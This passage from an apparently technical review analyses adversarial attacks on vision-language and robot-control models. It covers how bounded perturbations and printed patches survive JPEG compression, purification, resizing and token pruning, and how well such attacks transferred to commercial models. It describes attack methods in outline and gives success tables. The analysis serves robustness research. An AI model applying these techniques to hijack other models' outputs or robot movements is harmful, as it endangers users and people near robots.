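The lowest attack success rates probably include some ordinary mistakes. If a question has only two plausible answers, any mistake gives the attacker's answer. Cao and colleagues do not report a success rate for processed pictures without a perturbation, but their other results suggest the same. After DiffPure, the models answered between 75% and 92% of the unrelated questions correctly, and MiniGPT-4, which did worst on those, also had the highest apparent attack success. Three different attacks all had success rates between 4% and 11% after DiffPure, as one would expect if little of any perturbation was left.

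BLIP-2's 22% after JPEG compression has a similar problem and may overstate how much of the attack survived. The compression itself evidently disturbed BLIP-2, which afterwards answered only about 65% of the unrelated questions correctly, whichever of the three attacks had been used, while InstructBLIP answered about 93% correctly.

All these perturbations were chain-unaware, so the low rates say little about an attacker who had planned for JPEG or the purifiers.

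### Why some transfer attacks should be coarser

There are two reasons to expect some perturbations to survive better even if nobody designed them to pass through JPEG.

The first comes from random cropping, which several recent transfer attacks use. At each step, the program crops a different part of the picture and resizes it to the encoder's usual input size, so the position and scale of the perturbation keep changing. A one-pixel shift inverts a pattern of one-pixel stripes, so the gradient at one step cancels changes made at another. The same shift hardly affects a shape 30 pixels wide. Coarser changes should therefore be the ones that accumulate, as in expectation over transformation.

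The second reason is that different encoders probably respond more similarly to the shapes that make something look like a dog than to the exact texture of its pixels. Fine detail that affects only one encoder is less useful in a perturbation aimed at features that several encoders share. Lu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the stop-sign patterns that survived resizing.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, combine random crops with five substitute models and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Their attack starts with a copy of the target picture shrunk to a quarter of its width and enlarged again, which keeps its rough layout. It then uses a copy shrunk to half width and enlarged, and finally the original. They argue that an attack that starts with the full-resolution target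 tends to get stuck in fine detail specific to the substitute models.

Ablation tests on 100 image pairs and five models measured how much each component mattered by removing them one at a time. None of these comparisons added JPEG compression or resizing, so they measure transfer rather than survival under image processing.

| Version of the attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.4% |
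| Without the coarse-to-fine targets | 77.6% |
| Without the selection of matching picture regions | 76.2% |
| Without the chosen intermediate layers of the encoders | 62.8% |

The coarse-to-fine targets helped least, and another result fits poorly with the idea that they helped by removing fine detail. Wang and colleagues compared nine combinations of methods for shrinking and enlarging the target, and nearest-neighbour resizing in both directions worked best. It produces sharp-edged blocks, which contain plenty of fine detail, while the smoother bilinear and bicubic methods did worse. Wang and colleagues think smoothing damages the outlines that the attack needs. This is plausible, but if so, the benefit comes more from a simpler layout than from removing fine detail.

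A coarse target also doesn't force the perturbation to be coarse, because the attack can use any pattern of pixels that produces matching encoder outputs. Establishing that these perturbations are coarser would require measuring their frequencies, since the success rates in the table don't show this.

### A patch in front of a robot

The clearest case of a perturbation surviving image processing is an attack on robots. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs movements instead of words. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) placed a picture in the camera's view that made such models do what the attacker chose, such as stand still.

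Han and colleagues made the patch with a diffusion model. The program starts from an ordinary image, adds noise and removes it in many small steps, adjusting the image at each step to make it better at triggering the chosen movement. It also keeps the image close to what the diffusion model would have produced without the attack, so the finished patch looks like a natural picture. They computed each patch over many camera frames and instructions, so it had to work as the scene changed.

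The experiments tested two models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. An attack counts as successful if the robot fails to complete its task for any reason.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, no JPEG | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary patch, no JPEG | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Attack patch, JPEG quality 10 | 90% | 100% |

The patch still worked nearly every time at JPEG quality 10, which is far harsher than anything in the earlier JPEG tables. Han and colleagues compare these rates with the 23% and 14% in the first row, but that comparison overstates the attack's effect. An ordinary patch also made OpenVLA fail considerably more often than that, presumably because it hides part of the view or distracts the model. Han and colleagues also don't describe a run at quality 10 without an attack patch, so we can't tell how often compression alone would have caused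 a failure.

A second measure, how often the robot made the movement the attacker chose, makes it more likely that the patch was responsible. When the attacker used OpenVLA's weights and the images were unprocessed, the robot made that movement in 82% of its steps on average, compared with 25% without a patch. The share stayed fairly close to the unprocessed level after JPEG compression, added noise or bit-depth reduction. It fell most under the harshest JPEG and bit-depth settings, mainly for OpenVLA. Compression that merely confused the robot would be less likely to produce that one movement, though a confused robot may well stand still.

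Unlike most of the attacks above, the patch isn't restricted to small changes in pixel values. It had a modest effect when it covered 1% of the picture or less. Robots failed 77% of the time when it covered 2%, and 99% of the time when it covered 5%, which is about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

That freedom is probably enough to explain why JPEG did so little. At quality 10, the usual brightness table has a rounding step of 55 for one of the coarsest patterns and 255, the cap in most encoders, for the finest. A perturbation bounded by 8/255 can change a coefficient by at most 64, which is less than half a step in the finest pattern, so a coefficient that started at zero rounds back to zero. A patch whose brightness varies by 50 grey levels root-mean-square can produce coefficients of up to 400. JPEG therefore affects the patch much as it affects any other object in the scene,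 and a picture that still shows the cup will usually still show the patch.

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and put it in front of a real robot arm that was supposed to place a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, carried on when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This test included a real printer, room lighting and a camera, but they give no success rate for it. (The columns headed "physical" in their main results are also simulations. They refer to patches computed on a model trained with recordings of real robots.)

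### Size, frequency or objective

The robot patch survived quality 10 and the attack on Qwen-VL failed at quality 90, but this comparison can't identify a cause because the models, the size of the changes and the attacker's aims all differ. The criterion for success matters too, because a robot can fail in many ways, while a targeted attack on a question has to produce one particular answer.

Cao and colleagues' tests come closest to isolating one factor. They ran two rival attacks on the same pictures with the same encoder, bound and number of steps, so the attacks differ mainly in their objective. MF-ii matches the encoder's output for a reference picture. Chain-of-Attack combines image and text features and updates them as it goes. The table gives the share of each attack's original success rate that remained after JPEG compression, calculated from the paper's figures.

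| Model | Cao and colleagues' attack | Chain-of-Attack | MF-ii |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 27% | 24% | 26% |
| InstructBLIP | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 25% | 26% |
| LLaVA | 21% | 14% | 16% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 18% | 15% | 19% |

On three of the five models, JPEG removed nearly the same proportion of each attack's success, so Cao and colleagues' attack did better after JPEG mostly because it had done better before. On InstructBLIP and LLaVA, their attack kept a clearly larger share of its success, so the objective may matter somewhat. The real difference could be larger than the table shows, because ordinary mistakes make up more of the weaker attacks' remaining successes. But at a bound of 8/255, JPEG removed most of each attack's effect, whatever its objective.

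The evidence that low spatial frequency helps patches survive JPEG compression is suggestive but incomplete. Han and colleagues measured how much neighbouring pixels differ within their patches and found them smoother than patches from three older methods that adjust pixels directly. Patches from at least two of those methods also made OpenVLA fail almost every time in simulation. However, Han and colleagues give JPEG results only for their own patch. Testing the rougher patches at the same JPEG settings would have shown whether smoothness matters when size and initial strength are about equal. If the rougher patches survived equally well, patch size would be the better explanation.

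Nobody seems to have separated the effect of perturbation size from other factors for a still-image vision-language model. The best available comparison is Hussain and colleagues' test on deepfake detectors, in which larger perturbations and averaging over transformations each helped the attack. A similar experiment on a vision-language model would keep the model, question and success criterion fixed, compute perturbations at several size bounds with and without random crops, and compress all the resulting images with the same JPEG settings.

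So far, perturbation size looks like the strongest factor in survival. The only attack that clearly survived heavy compression had no limit on its pixel values. Coarseness probably helps a bounded perturbation survive, as it did with classifiers, but the tests on vision-language models don't show by how much.

### Tokens discarded inside the model

To save computation, some systems discard some of the image tokens after the encoder has processed the picture, either before or within the language model. This is called token pruning, and it often removes the tokens that receive the least attention. It is another selection step, but it selects among tokens instead of pixels.

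Unlike cropping out a perturbed region, pruning its tokens can leave some of the perturbation's effect in the remaining tokens, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. Random pruning is also unlikely to remove all of a local adversarial patch. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers the equivalent of about 13 of the 256 encoder patches. If a system dropped half its tokens at random, the chance of dropping all 13 would be less than one in 8,000.

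Real pruning, however, selects tokens by some criterion rather than at random. If the system keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, the selection depends partly on the image. A perturbation could therefore make the system keep the tokens that carry it, or drop the ones that show what the user asked about. The perturbation could also fail because the attacker computed it on a model that kept every token. Learned frame selectors in video raise a similar problem. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested pruning, so their results don't show which of these effects would be larger.

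### Commercial models and complete chains

Wang and colleagues tested their attack on six commercial models through the companies' interfaces. They asked each model to describe the perturbed picture in one sentence, and another language model scored from 0 to 1 how similar that sentence was to the description of the target picture. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which on their scale means the two descriptions have roughly the same subject, possibly with details missing. A score above 0.8 requires the descriptions to be closely related.

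| Model | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 30.7% |

The weakest rival attack tested did not pass the 0.5 threshold on any of the six, so coincidence explains almost none of these results. They are a serious warning about bounded perturbations, because the attackers had neither the targets' weights nor any feedback from them. The three companies have since released newer models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

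Cao and colleagues' attack did much worse on commercial systems. On 500 pictures, it produced the chosen answer 16.6% of the time on GPT-4 and 8.2% on Gemini 2.5. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because this attack used half the perturbation bound and had to change the answer to one specific question.

The researchers added no processing step in either set of commercial tests. The companies' software may have resized or re-encoded the pictures before the model received them, in which case the successful perturbations survived those changes. But the steps are unknown, and Wang and colleagues' pictures were apparently only 224 pixels a side, so they probably didn't need shrinking. An operational photograph several thousand pixels a side would go through much more processing.

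In the processing tests on open models, the step before the model is known, but each test applies only one step. A photograph sent through a messaging service may be shrunk and compressed, saved again by the recipient, and then resized for the encoder. The single-step rates can't simply be multiplied to predict the result, because a perturbation that survives JPEG has probably lost its finest detail and may lose less in the next resize. Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments on classifiers showed that an attack can behave quite differently when several steps are applied in sequence.

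Of these studies, only the robot demonstration covered the full physical path from a printed picture through a camera to the model's output. It used one robot arm, one fixed camera and a plainly visible patch.
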